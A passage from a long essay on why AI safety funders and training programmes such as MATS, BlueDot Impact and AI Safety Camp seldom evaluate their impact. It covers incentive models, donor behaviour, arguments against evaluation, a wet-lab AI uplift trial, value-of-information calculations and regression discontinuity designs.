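| Sceptics | £2 million | 20 | A rigorous study only |

The director raises £5 million from the first two groups with publicity alone. A study that finds 20 or more added people per £1 million brings in the sceptics and raises the total to £7 million. A result between 10 and 20 changes nothing. A result between 2 and 10 drives away the middle group and cuts the total to £1 million. The director therefore stands to gain £2 million or lose £4 million from a study, and pays for it whatever the result.

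Let p be the director's estimate of the chance of a result of at least 20, and q the chance of a result between 2 and 10. Ignoring even worse results, and with a study that costs £180,000, the expected gain in millions of pounds is:

2p − 4q − 0.18

A director who is confident in the fellowship and puts p at 60% and q at 20% expects to gain £220,000 from the study, so it is worth commissioning. If the director instead puts them at 40% and 30%, the expected result is a loss of £580,000, which is a financial reason not to commission it. This second director may still sincerely think that the money would do more good in the fellowship than anywhere else.

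Chance adds to the risk. The standard error in the fellowship's comparison is 8.4 percentage points, or about five people, which is 2.8 per £1 million. A fellowship that truly added 12 people per £1 million would still have about a one in four chance of scoring below 10 and losing the middle group. Small programmes, including nearly all those in AI safety, face more of this risk than large ones.

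How much the middle group demands also matters. If it would accept 4 added people per £1 million, the director could publish the honest figure of 5 without losing anyone. If it demanded 30, hardly any programme could satisfy it with a rigorous study, and every advocate would do better with publicity.

The trap depends on donors taking publicity at face value. Suppose the middle group instead assumed that any programme without a study added only about 5 people per £1 million. It would then give nothing until it saw better evidence. In the model, the director would have no support from that group to lose by running a study, and skipping the study would mean going without the group's donations.

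### Money that arrives without evidence

Some AI safety programmes have raised a lot of money with little published evidence. Kairos, which runs training programmes, raised $50 million on the basis of what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people. BlueDot Impact has raised $35 million despite not explaining its claim about graduates' jobs. When the auditor of 17 training programmes suggested comparing fellows with rejected applicants, one reader replied that nobody should care about measuring whether the programmes work, because they do.

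A leader of MATS raised a related problem when he considered the value of a randomised trial of his programme. A trial might show how fellowships compare with other ways of reducing AI risk, but he wrote that most of those alternatives were also saturated with funding. When money is plentiful, even an excellent result may not attract much more of it, while a bad result could still do damage. This further weakens the incentive to run the trial.

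Donors could change this by asking for evidence. Future Matters, a think tank in Berlin, spoke to 22 major donors who earn to give, meaning that they take well-paid jobs in order to donate. Thirteen of them, including four of the six who worked at frontier AI companies, could not tell whether work on AI governance achieves anything. If the 22 were a random sample, the share among all such donors would probably lie between about 39% and 77%. The thirteen were still giving large sums, though they may have asked for evidence and received an unconvincing answer.

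An adviser to wealthy donors, commenting on the survey, argued that donors choose to remain uninformed by not asking the right questions at the right time. He described a grantee that had reported making 20 policy recommendations. When he pressed for more, he learned that governments had fully or partly adopted only 20% of them. Four adopted recommendations might be a good result, but the grantee had not reported that figure and the donor had not asked for it. The adviser sells help with monitoring, so he has an interest in finding too little of it, but his example shows that donors can learn a lot by asking one follow-up question.

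He also credited donors with a decent motive. Many had stopped demanding long reports, which almost nobody read, to save charities time. A charity worker replied that even a short list of targets takes longer than the half-day he had suggested, especially when several funders each negotiate their own.

The private assessments of MATS and ML4Good show that some funders ask for evidence. These examples fit the idea that programmes produce evidence when a funder requests it but have little reason to show it to anyone else.

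### A small field where people know one another

In March 2026, a former grant-maker at Coefficient Giving estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Many of the people they fund may later be their colleagues, reviewers or employers. When someone asked publicly why AI safety had no equivalent of GiveWell, one answer was that candid evaluation is missing because people in the field are friendly with one another. Another was that those who could evaluate well would rather work for a big funder or on AI safety itself.

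Conflicts of interest also rule out some potential reviewers. Nuño Sempere left five of the Long-Term Future Fund's 28 grants out of his review for this reason. The MATS leader said he would gladly pay for an independent evaluator of AI safety programmes, but that it would also judge his own programme. The auditor could write freely partly because she was new to the field and had no stake in any of the programmes.

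Pritchett expected advocates of different programmes within the same cause to keep quiet about each other's poor results. Someone with an effective programme could gain by publicising a rival's failures, but the rival could retaliate, so they all agree instead that the cause needs more money. AI safety has the same conditions, although nobody has shown that people in the field keep quiet for this reason. They often argue in public about companies and strategies, sometimes harshly, but they may be more reluctant to say that a particular grantee has achieved nothing.

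Kindness is another reason for that reluctance. Sempere withheld most of his verdicts because he imagined that some people would find a public review unfair or stressful, and that others might then treat them worse. Most of those who failed had taken a reasonable gamble and lost. His judgements were also speculative, and a mistaken one could seriously harm the person it was about.

These are good reasons to protect an individual who received $30,000 to study a hard problem for a year, but they apply much less to an organisation that has raised tens of millions of dollars and advertises its success rate. Some individuals would also accept publication. One person who received a grant in 2019 replied to Sempere's post with permission to publish the review of it. The head of the charity that ran the fund wanted more outside reviews and raised the idea of paying $2,000 for any that readers rated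 highly enough, whatever it found. So at least one funder was open to criticism at the time, and Sempere's reluctance came from concern for grantees rather than pressure from the funder.

### Access, promises and punishment

Government institutes depend on the organisations they test. The UK AI Security Institute has no legal right to see a developer's models, and its 17-day loss of early access in September 2026 showed how easily developers can withhold them. A useful evaluation of the institute would show which developers had ignored its reports, but publishing that could embarrass a company whose cooperation the institute will soon need. This gives the institute a motive to stay silent, though it doesn't show that the institute has ever suppressed a finding. The institute has reported weaknesses in every system it examined, but not the share that each developer fixed, which would let readers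 compare developers.

Groups that work on policy have a similar problem with politicians. Future Matters warned that an organisation can ruin its most important relationships by publicly claiming credit for a decision. A minister may be glad to use a think tank's idea but not want the think tank to say so publicly. In that case, the groups with the most influence may be able to publish the least evidence of it, and published success stories would be a biased guide to which groups succeed.

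AI companies face a different penalty. Critics attacked Anthropic for revising its safety policy, and Karnofsky complained about this. He had earlier felt pressure over the company's risk assessments, which put Anthropic in much the same position as one of Campbell's trapped administrators. He expects the company to find it easier to be honest in its new risk reports, because their conclusions no longer trigger such drastic consequences.

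The critics mainly complained that Anthropic had withdrawn a promise. Admitting a mistake seems much less damaging when nobody was relying on the person who made it. Scott Alexander and Coefficient Giving's careers team both admitted misjudgements, but neither had promised anyone a particular result. Campbell's advice to announce policy B alongside policy A would have helped Anthropic more than it would help a grant-maker, which can usually change its plans without breaking a commitment.

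### What staff get credit for

Development aid agencies and their staff earn rewards "from doing, not from building evidence or learning", according to an article in Boston Review. For a long time the main measures of performance were the number of projects launched and the amount of money spent. Under that system, an official who delays a project to collect baseline data looks slow, and managers regularly divert evaluation funds to running projects.

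AI safety grant-makers are under similar pressure to move on to the next grant. The former Coefficient Giving employee expected the field's 30 to 60 grant-makers to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, or about $17 million to $33 million each. If one of them awarded money at an even pace over a 48-week year, taking two weeks to find out what an old grant achieved would delay about $0.7 million to $1.4 million in new grants. He had seen promising proposals wait too long, or fail outright, because nobody had time to assess them. Applicants notice such delays at once, while few people notice that an old grant was never reviewed.

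He was writing to explain what grant-makers do and to attract more of them, and he listed many parts of the job besides choosing grants, including advising grantees, hiring, writing strategy memos and introducing people to one another. The list was not meant to be complete, and advising a grantee involves learning how its work is going, but he did not mention going back to check what past grants had achieved.

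People who don't work for funders also have little to gain from looking back. One writer compared AI safety charities annually for many years, then stopped. The work had become painful, he couldn't tell how many people it helped, and posts that took far less effort were just as popular. Some donors told him, sometimes years later, that they had used his comparisons. After he stopped, another reader offered to pay for new editions.

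### Green-Lowe's criticism of grant-makers

Jason Green-Lowe thinks the problem starts earlier, with how funders choose grants. He ran the Center for AI Policy, an American lobbying group that suspended its work in 2025 after major AI safety funders declined to support it. That June, he examined the careers of grant-makers at five funders and found that none had made grants at a traditional foundation. Most had built their careers within effective altruism, the movement that many AI safety funders came from. He concluded that they had never learned standard methods, such as scoring applications against written criteria.

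Open Philanthropy had published six criteria for its AI governance grants. Green-Lowe could find at most three of them in the letter rejecting his group, which contained no scores. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that no functional fund in the world used formal criteria. Green-Lowe had spent five years helping to run funding rounds that used formal criteria to assess homelessness services. For example, a rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for getting clients health insurance.

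Written criteria make later review easier because they record what a funder hoped to get. Open Philanthropy could also have afforded to develop them. It was giving more than $100 million a year to AI governance, and Green-Lowe assumed overheads of 11% to 15%. Five percent of that overhead would pay for a couple of full-time staff to do the work.

Green-Lowe has an obvious grievance, though he sent the funders a draft so that they could correct his facts. He is only partly right that the funders work informally. Open Philanthropy staff attached hundreds of scored forecasts to the grants they recommended, and Longview Philanthropy, another of the five, says that it gives donors quantitative predictions. Such predictions are more useful for a later review than points awarded to an application. His best example, the homelessness programmes, also weakens his claim about training. Federal law required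 those programmes to be scored, so the rigour may have come more from the law than from the grant-makers' experience. The scoring rewarded apartments provided and clients insured, without estimating what would have happened otherwise.

People disagree about whether outside experience would help. The MATS leader argued that an evaluator needs deep knowledge of AI safety strategy, which is scarce, and that Coefficient Giving employs most of the people who have it. Others replied that measuring impact is a separate skill and that few AI safety specialists have trained in it. A review team could easily include both kinds of expert. People without specialist knowledge can also find important gaps. The audit found that none of the 17 programmes had published a comparison group, and noticing this didn't require understanding the research.

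### Does rigour fall as funding rises?

If these incentives matter, programmes with little money should be more willing to seek evidence than rich ones, because they have less to lose. AI Safety Camp seems to fit this pattern. It has a small budget, and it is the only one of the 17 programmes that has commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including the least flattering estimate. The audit concluded that rigour appeared to fall as funding rose.

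The MATS leader called this a selection effect. He believed the camp had commissioned the assessment because its fundraising was going badly, and that better-funded programmes had no strong incentive to do the same. He meant this as a defence of those programmes, but Pritchett's model also predicts it. Suppose the invented fellowship had only the £1 million from its core supporters. A strong result could then raise the total to £7 million and a fair one to £5 million, while a result between 2 and 10 would leave it at £1 million. The director would risk little more than the cost of the study.

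The auditor and the MATS leader disagree more about what the richer programmes lack. The auditor thinks they lack rigour. The MATS leader suggests that a large funder had already examined these programmes closely in private, and that they are rich because it was confident in them. If he is right, the lack of public evidence doesn't indicate that the money was badly spent. Coefficient Giving could largely settle the matter for MATS by publishing redacted versions of its investigations.

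One camp is weak evidence for a general rule. The camp is also the oldest programme in the audit, dating from 2018, so it had more former participants with careers to trace. At the other end of the funding range, MATS has the most money of the 17 programmes, according to its leader, and publishes more data than most. A better test would be to follow individual programmes over time to see whether they published less, or less carefully, after a large grant. BlueDot Impact would be a good place to start, since its follow-up of everyone on its 2022 course was far more careful than the 25% figure it now advertises without defining.

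The camp's experience gives other programmes little incentive to be open. According to the audit, the camp has never held a grant from a major funder, so a published outside assessment was evidently not enough to win one. The funders may have had good reasons not to support it, including the assessment's modest estimates. But other programmes can see that the one with the best public evidence is still among the poorest.

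### Other foundations have the same problem

Complaints about evaluation are just as common in the rest of philanthropy. *Priorities for a New Decade*, an article about American social programmes, reports that funders don't consistently ask for the right kind of evidence at the right time. Charities struggle to raise money for data collection, partly because watchdogs mark them down for administrative spending. A post from the Hewlett Foundation, a large American grant-maker, lists the usual excuses for not evaluating a programme, such as not having the money or the time to collect baseline data. AI safety organisations give several of the same excuses.

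Foundations that do pay for evaluations don't necessarily learn from them. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Evaluation and Foundations* describes evaluators who depend on foundations for much of their income and feel pressure, usually subtle, to soften bad news. It borrows the term "ceremonial evaluation" for data that funders request, collect and approve but never use. An AI safety funder that copied standard practice could easily end up doing the same. Pritchett himself came to doubt that outsiders could force organisations to learn. In slides published by the Center for Global Development, he wrote that practitioners resist impact evaluation because they correctly see it as hostile to their interests, and he recommended helping them test and adjust their own work instead.

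None of these accounts gives figures for how often funders look back, so they cannot show whether AI safety funders do so less often than other foundations. But they make it unlikely that the problem is unique to AI safety. Even GiveWell, which works in a field with far more data and a strong culture of evidence, only began systematic look-backs in 2025.

Most AI safety funding comes from a handful of large funders that can investigate for themselves. GiveWell, by contrast, publishes its reasoning partly because it advises many smaller donors who cannot do their own investigations. A field with a few big donors has less need for public evidence, although smaller donors, applicants and rival programmes would all benefit from it. Having few funders also makes the lack of evaluation easier to fix. If Coefficient Giving required a comparison group from every training programme it funded, much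 of the field would have one within a couple of cohorts.

### Rare, or just unpublished?

The theories differ on what happens in private. Campbell's administrators care most about what gets published, so they might well look at the results themselves and keep quiet. An advocate in Pritchett's model doesn't commission the study, because even a private one costs money and could leak.

For large grants, Coefficient Giving's private investigations of MATS fit Campbell's account better. The former Coefficient Giving grant-maker wrote that many of the most impressive successes he knew of were too sensitive to describe, and suggested that people considering the career ask grant-makers for examples in person. Those successes may be too sensitive to publish, but a funder that shares its successes only in conversation has even less reason to mention its failures.

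Comparisons with what would have happened otherwise seem to be rare in private too. When the auditor and others urged MATS to follow up rejected applicants or randomise a cohort, its leader cited the alumni survey, said an updated impact analysis was on the way, and argued against randomising. He did not say that MATS or its funder had already made such a comparison, though that could have ended the argument. ML4Good's assessment had no comparison group either, even though it was written for a funder.

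## Are the reasons for not evaluating good ones?

An institution can benefit from not evaluating its past work and still be right that evaluation isn't worth the trouble. People in AI safety give five main arguments for leaving past work unexamined. Most are sound objections to one kind of study, such as one that assigns places by lottery or one that tries to judge total impact, but they don't rule out cheaper kinds.

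### Nobody can observe a lower chance of catastrophe

The most fundamental argument has four steps:

1. AI safety work matters mainly because it lowers the chance of a catastrophe.
2. Nobody can observe that chance, so evaluators have to measure something else, such as jobs or published papers.
3. These substitutes may mislead, because experts disagree about whether even some famous safety work did good or harm.
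4. An evaluation could therefore reach a confident conclusion that is wrong, which is worse than having none.

The second step is correct, and waiting hardly helps. Suppose an intervention either cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1% or did nothing, and an evaluator thinks the two equally likely. Ten years then pass without a catastrophe. The chance of ten such years was about 90% at the lower risk and 82% at the higher one, so the evaluator should be only 52.5% confident that the intervention worked.

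The best-known dispute behind the third step concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on this method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he saw it as a first step towards solving harder safety problems. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

In early 2023, Christiano looked back on this work and still thought it had been worthwhile. He argued that researchers had to try the simple method before they could study how it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same technical ingredients. His critics replied that feedback training had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems, and that it hid bad behaviour without fixing the cause. Christiano thought that the method had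 made little commercial difference up to then, and that others would have developed it once it became commercially important. He guessed that his work in those years had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

One critic thought the effect was much larger. He estimated that ChatGPT had attracted about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and he credited feedback training with most of its success. Christiano answered that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. He thought ChatGPT drew attention because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved.

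Christiano and the critic made more progress once they compared numbers. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Microsoft then released a chatbot that it had apparently trained without human feedback, and the chatbot behaved much worse than ChatGPT. The critic took this as evidence that feedback training had been commercially decisive, while Christiano blamed poor training data. The critic offered to bet on what would happen if Microsoft tried to fix the chatbot without feedback training.

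This exchange turned part of a disagreement about whether the work did good or harm into a question about a number of weeks, with a rough comparison to argue over. It did not settle whether the work was good for the world, and Christiano was judging his own record. But someone who had refused to evaluate the work because experts disagreed would have learned less.

Evaluators can check the early steps in a theory of change even when experts disagree about the last one. If the invented fellowship added nobody to the field, it did no good or harm through added people, regardless of who is right about feedback training. A bad result at an early step would therefore show that the fellowship had no effect by that route, while a good result would leave the final effect uncertain.

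The argument would also rule out the way funders choose grants, which is by looking at papers, hires and references. If this evidence is too misleading to judge past grants, it is too misleading to choose new ones. Ryan Kidd, the MATS leader who responded to the audit of 17 training programmes, cited the dispute over feedback training himself, but he said that such difficulties were no reason to stop trying. They are, however, a good reason not to assume that more hires mean less risk.

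### Time is short

Kidd himself objected to randomising. He thinks only a few years probably remain before artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities, so every cohort matters. He described the mood at MATS as a constant "wartime mentality". Choosing slightly weaker fellows could do serious harm later, mainly by wasting the time of the best mentors. These mentors are volunteers who pick their own fellows, and MATS regards them as its main clients. A lottery among good applicants could drive them away.

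This is a strong argument against a lottery, but as the auditor pointed out, it doesn't apply to a study of past cohorts, which does not require MATS to randomise anyone or ask a mentor to accept a fellow they did not choose. The career histories such a study needs are mostly public.

A study of past cohorts does take staff time. Suppose one person in a team of ten spends four weeks a year on it, which is a little under 1% of the team's working time. The study is worth that time if the team learns enough to do the rest of its work 1% better, which seems easy to achieve.

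Kidd also asked what the equivalent of a challenge trial would be for MATS. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to find out sooner whether a vaccine works. People considered such trials during the COVID-19 pandemic because the need for a vaccine was urgent, so his comparison is a better argument for evaluating quickly than for not evaluating. He suggested that a panel of experts could rate fellows' research at the end of the programme, or that someone could build a database tracking the careers of everyone working in AI safety.

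He added that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers faster, and only partly to bring in people who would never have entered the field otherwise. That aim is reasonable and easy to measure. An evaluator could compare how long fellows and similar applicants took to start their first safety job. If 100 fellows each started six months earlier than they otherwise would have, the field would gain 50 years of work.

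Short timelines do weaken the case for slow studies. Someone who expects artificial general intelligence in three years has little use for a study that takes two and a half years to produce results.

### Results arrive too late

Anthropic has made this argument about biological risk. In February 2026, it wrote that it had supported an extensive trial in a wet lab, where people handle real cells and chemicals. It said the results were ambiguous, especially because more powerful models come out before such studies finish.

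Anthropic did not name the trial, but it was probably the one that Active Site, a nonprofit, ran in summer 2025. That trial measured how much AI models help novices, not what any safeguard achieved, so it was a form of model testing. But a slow evaluation of a safeguard would have the same timing problem.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with the AI models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks.

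So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes this as a positive trend that is not statistically significant.

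In an essay for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote that developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Four people had worked on the trial for more than a year, and it cost $1.9 million. By the time the results came out in February 2026, the leading developers had already replaced the models it studied.

An old result can still be useful. Experts had disagreed about how many novices could do this work without AI, and the trial provided a baseline. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results, including virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the least accurate, with median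 forecasts of 30% and 40%.

The results also changed some forecasters' estimates of the danger. Parry and colleagues asked them how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 kept it the same. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together, though this may be partly because the forecasters had seen one another's answers. The forecasters' median estimate was 0.7% if a repeat of the trial were to find that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

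Nine months after the trial was published, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) made a further finding by going back to the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks (*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with passing a planning step that required only a computer. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most lacked practical skill. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate among those with a workable plan may have been as high as 41%. Bad advice from the models was part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

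The trial is therefore weak reassurance about current models, and Hong and colleagues warned against using it to estimate the worst case. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still cites the trial, along with a study of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Together, the studies suggest that AI helped novices much more on a computer than at a laboratory bench.

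To address the timing problem, Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months instead of tying trials to releases, and using the results to check the faster tests that developers run on each new model. METR's essay limits this approach to decisions that a developer can reverse. A company that sells access to a model can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, but one that has published the model's weights can't recall them.

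How quickly a result goes out of date depends on how quickly its subject changes. AI models change within months, while a fellowship may keep much the same course and selection process for several years, although the job market around it can shift. Kidd said that the most important results of MATS, such as new research organisations, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear, so they should already have appeared for older cohorts, though not yet for the current one.

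### A few large successes matter most

Averages can mislead when most of the value comes from rare hits. If one grant in 100 produces most of a fund's value, a review of 23 grants, the number Sempere judged, would include no such grant about 79% of the time. The reviewer would then see only modest results and underestimate the fund's value.

Training programmes can make a similar argument. Someone who selects participants for ML4Good said that a 15-person course is mostly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined, though he called this a rough impression. Comparing the weakest people admitted with the strongest people rejected would leave out those three.

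The auditor replied that the best candidates are also the most likely to have entered AI safety without help. Whether she is right depends on how much help they needed. Suppose each of the top three would do 50 units of good in the field and each of the other 12 would do 10, for totals of 150 and 120 units. If the course raises the chance that each of the 12 enters the field from 60% to 75%, it adds 18 units. To add as much through the top three, it would have to raise each one's chance by 12 percentage points. If they already had a 95% chance of entering, it could raise that by at most 5 points, which would add 7.5 units.

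The reply is plausible but unproven. A course could also help the best people start sooner or do better work, and a few months of an exceptional researcher's time may be worth a great deal. Evaluators could test this by following strong applicants who turned down a place, although some will have declined because they had a better offer. The auditor accepted that a comparison near the admission line is more useful for deciding whether to expand a programme than whether it should exist.

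Hits-based giving is a reason to study the hits more closely. Richardson's look at Timaeus took little effort and led him to a more modest claim. A fund can also pool several years of grants to make its sample more likely to include a hit. Reviewing the failures is still worthwhile, because a funder that expects most grants to fail needs to know whether any of them did harm.

### Publication can do harm

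Some findings, such as how someone got past a safeguard, would help attackers. Others could harm individuals. Rejected applicants, for example, gave programmes their details to get a place and may not want researchers to follow their careers. One commenter on the audit also wondered whether publishing impact assessments would corrupt a funder's decisions, presumably because applicants would learn what to say.

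Privacy and security concerns justify limiting what an institution publishes, but it can still do the study. Researchers can ask past applicants for consent and report only totals. Evaluating many interventions also poses little security risk. For example, knowing the share of fellows who found jobs would not help an attacker.

When the subject is dangerous, editing can remove most of the hazard. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks before authorising Hong and colleagues to publish. Anthropic redacts some passages from its published risk reports, and in certain cases its policy requires review by outsiders who see the full or nearly full text.

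Reviewers with this kind of access can still be critical. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. Anthropic gave METR non-public material, but METR still said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the rigour of the analysis.

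The UK AI Security Institute could also publish a pooled figure, such as the share of serious flaws that all developers together had fixed within 30 days, without describing any flaw or naming any company. When the pool is small, though, the figure can reveal one company's results. Suppose two developers each receive 25 reports, and the institute announces that they fixed 40 of the 50 flaws. A developer that fixed all 25 of its own can work out that its rival fixed 15. With only a handful of frontier developers, the institute might have to combine several periods or delay publication. Developers might also object to the figure because it was embarrassing, which is a much weaker reason for secrecy than danger.

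### What a study is worth

All five arguments affect how much a study is worth, and an institution can estimate this before paying for one. A study has no practical value if everyone would make the same decisions without it. If it might change a decision, its expected value is:

chance of a switch × improvement from switching × money still to be spent

Suppose a funder is about to renew a programme for £5 million and could first pay £100,000 for a study (these figures are illustrative). There is a 20% chance that the study will lead the funder to switch to an alternative that does 30% more good per pound. The study's expected benefit is then equal to that of spending another £300,000 on the current programme (0.20 × 0.30 × £5 million), which is three times what the study costs. The study would break even with only about a 7% chance of a switch (£100,000 divided by 30% of £5 million), so a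 funder who is fairly confident in a programme can still have good reason to evaluate it.

Delay reduces this value because the funder keeps spending while it waits. If the funder has spent half of the £5 million when the results arrive, they can improve only how it spends the rest, and the study is worth £150,000. If less than about £1.67 million, a third of the total, is left, the study is worth less than it costs.

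Noise reduces a study's value in two ways, because the funder may miss a better alternative or switch to a worse one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the alternative is 30% better (a gain of £1.5 million) and an 80% chance that it is 10% worse (a loss of £500,000). Without more information, the funder should renew, because switching would lose 2% on average. If a noisy study identifies a better alternative 70% of the time, that is worth 0.20 × 0.70 × £1.5 million, or £210,000. If it makes a worse alternative look better 10% of the time, that costs 0.80 × 0.10 × £500,000, or £40,000, which leaves a net value of £170,000.

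| Situation | Value of the study | Worth £100,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate study, all £5 million still open | £300,000 | Yes |
| Accurate study, half the money already spent | £150,000 | Yes |
| Accurate study, four-fifths already spent | £60,000 | No |
| Noisy study, all £5 million still open | £170,000 | Yes |
| Noisy study, half the money already spent | £85,000 | No |
| Funder will renew whatever the result | £0 | No |

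A study that is both late and noisy can therefore fail the test even if it would pass with only one of those problems. The table also leaves out the value of a study to other funders. If a second funder faces the same £5 million choice with the same odds and reads the published results, the accurate study is worth £600,000 to the two of them combined, at almost no extra cost. A funder that considers only its own grants will commission too few studies and publish too few of them.

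The laboratory trial looks affordable by the same reasoning. It cost $1.9 million, so it would pay for itself if it moved about $6.3 million of biosecurity spending to uses that were 30% better. Its benefit depends on whether developers, funders or governments did anything differently as a result. The forecasters' median estimate fell, but that alone did not change the chance of an outbreak.

For many interventions, a separate evaluation isn't worth the money. If a study has a 20% chance of making the spending it informs 30% more effective, it can cost up to 6% of that spending and still be worthwhile, which is within DSIT's guideline of 1 to 10%. For a $5,000 travel grant, that is $300, enough for an email and perhaps an hour or two of searching. A fund would do better to review a few hundred such grants together. Studying a programme isn't worthwhile if the law requires it to continue unchanged.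 A one-off event may not be worth studying either, unless people running similar events would use the results.

Studying a programme is also a poor use of money when every alternative is about equally good. If switching would do only 5% more good, the accurate study is worth £50,000, half its cost. It could still be worth its full cost if staff used it to improve the programme.

A funder can easily check whether a study is likely to matter. Before the funder commissions it, whoever will decide on renewing the programme can write down what they would do if the study found that the programme had added nobody to the field. If they would still renew it on the same terms, and nobody else needs the answer, the funder should not spend the £100,000 on the study.

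## Designs from programme evaluation

Once a funder knows that a study could change its decision, the choice of design depends mainly on how it selected the people or projects it supported. A fellowship that scores hundreds of applicants already has records on a comparison group, while a campaign for a single law has no such group.

| Intervention | Suitable design | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
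| Fellowship or grant round that scores applicants | Regression discontinuity, or a simpler comparison with near misses | Old scores and later careers |
| Programme with more good applicants than places | Lottery among near-equal applicants | A draw before the offers go out |
| Campaign for a law or policy | Contribution analysis and process tracing | Drafts, emails and interviews |
| Any grant with a plan | Indicators agreed before payment | A probability for each indicator and a yearly score |
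| Portfolio of grants with a shared goal | Outside evaluation of the strategy | Dated goals and a decision still to make |
| Institution with many similar projects | Independent evaluation unit | Access to files and a direct line to the board |

### Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off

Regression discontinuity suits programmes that score their applicants and admit everyone above a cut-off. Suppose the invented fellowship marks applications out of 100 and admits everyone who reaches 70. An applicant with 70 is probably about as able and motivated as one with 69, but only the applicant with 70 gets the training. If the chance of holding a safety job 18 months later rises gradually with the score and then jumps at 70, the training is the most likely cause of the jump:

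effect = expected outcome just above the cut-off − expected outcome just below it

Too few people score exactly 69 or 70 to compare them directly. The evaluator fits one line to the results of people above the cut-off and another to the results of people below it, extends both lines to 70, and measures the gap between them. Suppose the 60 fellows have scores spread evenly from 70 to 80 and a job rate of 75%, while the 60 near misses have scores spread evenly from 60 to 70 and a job rate of 60%. If each extra point of score goes with a job rate half a percentage point higher, the fellows' line is at 72.5% at the cut-off and the near misses' line is at 62.5%. The gap there is 10 percentage points, and the other 5 percentage points of the original gap come from selection. If the same gain held for all 60 fellows, the programme added 6 people instead of 9.

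Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied this design to early-career grants in the Netherlands. The national research funder ranked recent PhDs by review score and gave €250,000 to everyone above a strict cutoff. Of the applicants just above the cutoff, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those just below. Over eight years the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in further funding than the narrow losers, and by 2018, 28% of them were full professors, compared with 19% of the narrow losers. No other pair of neighbouring ranks differed in this way, so a difference in ability is an unlikely explanation.

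Part of the gap arose because only 40% of the losers applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners. But Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the funding threshold. A funder that judged these grants only by the winners' careers would have called them a success and missed that they had no measurable effect on research. AI safety programmes that measure careers by counting jobs should therefore track research as well.

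Researchers later repeated the analysis on 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Most of the programmes had no strict funding cutoff. Near the estimated cutoff, 20% of funded applicants won later funding, compared with 18% of unfunded ones, so the large Dutch effect may not be typical. Among people who applied again, the near misses, who had narrowly missed funding, had higher citation rates than the funded applicants. The researchers suspected that mainly the stronger near misses had reapplied. An AI safety programme could introduce the same bias by comparing only the fellows and near misses who stayed in the field.

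### How many people the comparison needs

The fellowship's single cohort gave a 95% interval of about −2 to +32 points. If the true gap is 15 points, a study with 60 people on each side has about a 43% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero. Pooling five programmes of that size gives 300 people on each side, reduces the standard error to 3.8 points and narrows the interval to about +8 to +22. It also raises the chance of excluding zero to about 98%.

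Fitting the two lines makes the estimate less precise, because the evaluator is estimating the lines at their ends rather than their middles. If scores are evenly spread, the standard error doubles. Even with five programmes pooled, the interval around the 10-point jump would then run from about −5 to +25, and excluding zero would take roughly 660 people on each side. One estimate puts the number of people finishing AI safety research programmes in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, so the field as a whole could reach that sample size within a few years, but no single programme could.

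Evaluators therefore have to choose between a fairly precise comparison that probably overstates the programme's effect and a less biased one that may be too imprecise to use. With five programmes, it would be sensible to publish both and to adjust the first for what applicants had done beforehand.

Pooling doesn't remove the problem of near misses who train elsewhere. If a quarter of them do and benefit as much as participants, a true gain of 20 points from training will look like 15. The pooled figure also cannot show which of the five programmes works best.

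### Running the study

A programme that has kept its old scores could proceed as follows:

1. Publish the analysis plan, with a date stamp, before anyone looks up a career. The main outcome might be a full-time AI safety job 18 months after the admission decision, with a list of the employers that count. Publications could be a secondary outcome.
2. Settle the legal basis. The programme needs fresh consent from past applicants or a documented case that it has a legitimate interest in the research. Future application forms can include a tick box.
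3. Include everyone within a chosen distance of the cut-off, including people who declined an offer or dropped out.
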